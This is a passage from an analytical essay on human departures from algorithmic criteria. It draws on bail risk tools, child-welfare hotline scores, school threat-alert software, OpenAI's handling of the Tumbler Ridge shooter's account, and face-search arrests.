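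| Chose a signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Chose cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Chose cash bail in total | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the scores moved the judge's decisions a little closer to the recommendations but didn't make them detectably more accurate. The researchers counted cash bail as an error if the person would not have committed a new offence, and a signature bond as an error if the person went on to commit one. They also found no sign that the judge had become better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

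Always following the recommendation would probably have been worse than ignoring the tool, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. For new arrests, the judge's own decisions were clearly better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better. Anyone who considers a needless detention nine times as bad as failing to detain someone who reoffends would therefore prefer the judge's decisions.

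Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that was as strict as they were, but the Wisconsin tool was stricter than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A tool can rank defendants well and still have its cut-off in the wrong place, so Dane County might have done better by keeping the scores and rewriting the matrix to recommend cash bail less often. If most of a police force's departures go in the same direction, it should check whether its criterion is too strict or too lenient before it praises or blames its officers.

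The researchers also estimated when a judge should follow the tool. They suggested following it only for defendants with fairly high scores on both scales and a warning flag for violence, but the gain was tiny. Even the best policy for showing recommendations would have prevented only about one wrong decision in 100.

These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, all from one county. Imai, the Harvard statistician among the researchers, had no final report on his publication list in October 2026. The researchers also tried Llama 3, a language model that is now old, and found that it recommended unnecessary cash bail even more often than the judge imposed it. They gave it only the risk tool's inputs, so it could not use anything else about the case.

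The accuracy measure is also limited because it considers only what a defendant would do on a signature bond. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, argues that a decision-maker also needs to know what would happen under the alternative. Suppose one man has a 40% chance of missing court on a signature bond and a 38% chance with cash bail, while another has a 25% chance on a signature bond and a 5% chance with cash bail. A risk score ranks the first man as the greater risk, but cash bail would reduce the second man's risk much more. A judge who gives the first man a signature bond against the tool's advice may have made a sensible choice, even if the man then misses court.

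### Departures for other reasons

Judges may also depart from a recommendation because they care about something it leaves out. In 1994 Virginia's legislature asked for a tool to identify the lowest-risk quarter of property and drug offenders bound for prison, so that judges could give them other punishments. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the tool changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Judges departed from its recommendations systematically, which suggests they had other aims.

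In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants, who tended to score high and were more likely to reoffend. This leniency was a mistake if the only aim was to prevent crime. If judges also considered young people less to blame, it may have been reasonable, and counting later offences wouldn't show whether it was.

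This defence of departures is weaker for face searches. A suspect's youth may be a good reason not to arrest him for a minor theft, but it is no reason to doubt that he is the person in the picture.

Bail decisions in Kentucky are a warning about unequal departures. Judges there could already see risk scores when, in June 2011, they also began to receive explicit recommendations for cases below a cut-off score, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), Plausibly Exogenous' summary of research by the economist Alex Albright. The final version of that research, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. If judges had been lenient to 50 of 100 such defendants without the recommendation, they would be lenient to between 65 and 70 with it.

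The recommendation gave the judges no new information about a defendant's risk. In an April 2025 version of the paper, Albright suggests that it reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who follows official advice can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. So when people rarely depart from a criterion, they may be afraid of blame rather than convinced that the criterion is right.

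In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants, even though the written recommendation was the same for both groups. A police force that examined only its overall departure rate would miss a pattern like this.

Public pressure can change how often people depart from the criteria without improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The extra compliance apparently put more people in jail without a clear benefit. A police chief who responds to a publicised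 mistake by telling officers to follow the criteria more closely could get a similar result if the criteria are poor.

### What child-protection workers knew

Being free to depart from a risk score seems to have helped call workers in Allegheny County decide which reports to the child welfare hotline warrant investigation. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the workers have the caller's account and hundreds of pieces of data from official records, including any criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare services. The score condenses the records into one number. Guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores, and workers need a supervisor's approval to override this default.

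After the county began using the tool, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of the information behind the scores, so workers saw incorrect scores for some children. The researchers could later calculate what those scores should have been. Workers changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong.

They could do this because they had other sources of information. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, workers could see the correct child welfare history in the county's data systems even when the tool had miscalculated it. They also used their experience and outside information to refer some cases for investigation despite low scores. A worker who heard a caller describe a child's injuries, or saw several earlier reports in the file, had a specific reason to doubt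 a low score.

The result shows that people can detect some kinds of machine error, but not that they can detect every kind. Anyone who opens the case file can see that a case history is wrong. But when a face search returns a close lookalike, a reviewer who looks harder at the two photographs may only become more convinced that they match. To catch that error, the reviewer would need other evidence, such as Shaun Thompson's passport or Jalil Richardson's timesheets. Police forces should therefore make this kind of evidence easy for reviewers to get, and not expect them to spot an error from the image alone.

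Cheng and colleagues studied the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), using four years of decisions and interviews with workers. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation would have been 20 percentage points. The workers' decisions reduced it to nine. In interviews, the workers said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limitations. For example, they could consider what the caller had alleged, which the score did not include.

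A smaller gap doesn't prove the decisions were more accurate, and the study's findings on accuracy were more mixed. The workers may have spared Black families unnecessary investigations, overlooked some children in danger, or both. Researchers can't easily separate these effects because an investigation can uncover harm that would otherwise remain unknown.

Still, departing from a criterion may make decisions fairer if the criterion itself is unfair. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* estimates that a machine-learning algorithm for New York bail decisions would recommend releasing white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than Black defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. The algorithm had no information on race. Someone who departed from its advice could narrow this gap, or widen it as the Kentucky judges did, so the effect on fairness can't be predicted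 without checking how people use their freedom to depart.

### A school threat with no room for context

Threat alerts create a different problem because they respond to a person's words, and what those words mean depends heavily on who said them and to whom. Many American schools use software that scans messages on students' school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. In August 2025 the Associated Press reported on a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had been teasing her about her tan by calling her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Software from the company Gaggle flagged the message.

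Police arrested her that morning. Her mother said they interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have used the alert as a teachable moment.

A 2023 state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The purpose is understandable, because children could die if a head teacher wrongly dismisses a threat. But the law moved the decision from teachers, who knew the girl and could ask her friends about the conversation, to police officers, who had much less context. A better rule could have required the school to spend an hour checking for a plan, a target and access to weapons before deciding whether to call the police, unless there was immediate danger.

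The law required a report, not an arrest, so the police could still have used their judgement after they learned about the joke. The case shows that people with discretion do not always use it well.

The Associated Press also obtained figures from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials decided that almost two thirds were not a problem, including more than 200 false alarms about homework. The alerts covered other concerns as well as threats, so these figures don't give an error rate for threats. But if a rule had required Lawrence to send every alert to the police, officers would have received nearly 800 that school officials didn't consider a problem.

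### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI followed a demanding criterion and did not contact the police. Canadian police allege that in February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and injured about 25 before taking her own life. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that she killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then attacked the nearby school. OpenAI had found her ChatGPT account in June 2025, using systems that look for misuse, and had banned it.

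OpenAI considered referring the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Its criterion for referral required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI had not identified credible or imminent planning, so it decided the account didn't meet the criterion.

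The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources said that the suspect had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026). About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police.

The scenarios involved serious harm, so the disagreement was probably about "credible" and "imminent". People could reasonably differ about whether a user's violent scenarios were fantasy or a real intention. The company's judgment that the harm was not imminent now looks correct, since the attack came eight months later. Following the criterion more closely would therefore not have led to a referral. The employees who wanted to call the police must have read the test more broadly than their leaders did, or thought that this case justified an exception.

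OpenAI said it set a high bar because over-enforcement could distress people, for example if police arrived at their homes unannounced, and raised privacy concerns. Under the rule for choosing a cut-off, the right bar depends heavily on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a mass shooting is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, and visiting someone who is planning one would prevent it one time in ten. Referring a user to police would then be worthwhile if the chance that they were planning an attack exceeded about one in 1,000. A user could meet that threshold without showing any sign of imminent planning. But of every 1,000 users police visited who only just met it, about 999 would not be planning an attack.

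The reviewers also lacked information that others had. Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with the police, and posts attributed to her on another website described an interest in violent content. A referral might have let the RCMP combine the chats with its own records, but nobody can know whether this would have prevented the attack. One attack also can't show that the criterion was wrong, because the company may have applied it to many similar accounts whose users never hurt anyone.

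OpenAI changed its approach under political pressure. In March, CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had told the company to strengthen its safeguards. Officials also asked it to recheck accounts it had already flagged, so that it could report any it should have sent to the RCMP. The article describes a revamp of OpenAI's policies and reporting system but gives no new wording for the criterion.

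Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that any system of this kind will produce false positives. He cited cases in which automatic reporting led to child abuse investigations of parents over pictures of their own children in the bath. He also thought society should help decide how such systems work rather than leave it to private companies.

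British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that the company failed to warn the police after flagging the conversations. The province also claims that promised safety reforms never arrived, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026), so the total can't show whether the company has started to refer more people or whether its referrals have become more accurate. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. They would be much more useful if they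 included how many accounts reviewers considered, what the police found after each referral, and how often someone became violent after OpenAI had decided not to report them.

The same announcement included both fixed and flexible limits on ChatGPT. OpenAI is restricting details of past mass attacks for everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking. ChatGPT will also be more cautious with information that someone could misuse when recent chats contain warning signs. A limit without exceptions is easier to justify for details of past attacks than for police referrals, because a historian who is refused them can look elsewhere, while a family can't easily undo an armed police visit.

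### Conditions that make a departure useful

People are most likely to improve on a criterion when they have relevant information that it leaves out. The child-protection workers had the correct case history, and the better bail judges seem to have used facts about defendants' lives that the algorithm lacked. Adding a person is not enough to improve decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review of published experiments, found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

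A written departure rule should therefore have reviewers state what information they have that the software didn't, such as a different name on the suspect's passport. A reviewer's impression that the face looks right wouldn't count, because it only repeats the match.

People also need to learn how their departures turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that telling people the correct answer after each case can help them judge how accurate they and the AI are, and how to combine the two. In real decisions, people often get only half of this feedback. A bail judge hears about the defendants she released who commit crimes, but not about those she needlessly detained, so she may become too strict. A police force similarly lacks feedback on the candidates its officers drop, and could get some by mixing practice files with known answers into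 reviewers' ordinary work.

The evidence for recorded reasons is weaker. Allegheny County's workers departed more often from wrong scores than from correct ones even though some overrides required approval, which suggests that a modest obstacle doesn't prevent good departures. But requiring approval doesn't guarantee that departures will be balanced. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers recommended overrides, which needed a supervisor's approval, in about 8% of cases, and nearly always asked for detention.

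None of these studies randomly assigned some reviewers to write down their reasons and compared them with reviewers who didn't have to. Until someone does, the best argument for recording reasons is that it allows researchers to study departures.

### The missing evidence on arrests

There is no equivalent of the bail studies for arrests made after a face search. The known mistakes came to light because something went wrong. Police forces don't publish how often officers drop a candidate despite a high score or make an arrest that the criteria don't support, or how often each kind of decision turns out to be right.

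A police force with enough cases could borrow the bail researchers' methods. It could randomly assign face search results to trained examiners, then compare what later evidence revealed about the candidates forwarded by strict and lenient examiners. It could also hide the similarity score from examiners in a random half of cases. Neither method would require officers to arrest anyone against their judgement.

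Establishing who was guilty would be harder, since a conviction may itself rest on the match and dropped charges don't prove innocence. Researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on the face, which many files won't contain. If they studied only the files that do, they would learn about the easier cases and might miss those where officers most need to use their judgement.

Researchers would also need many arrests. If 90% of arrests that followed the criteria were correct, compared with 85% of those that departed from them, researchers would need about 680 arrests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detroit ran only nine face searches in 2025, so it could not do this alone. New York's police or a group of British forces might be able to, if they began recording departures and outcomes in the same way.
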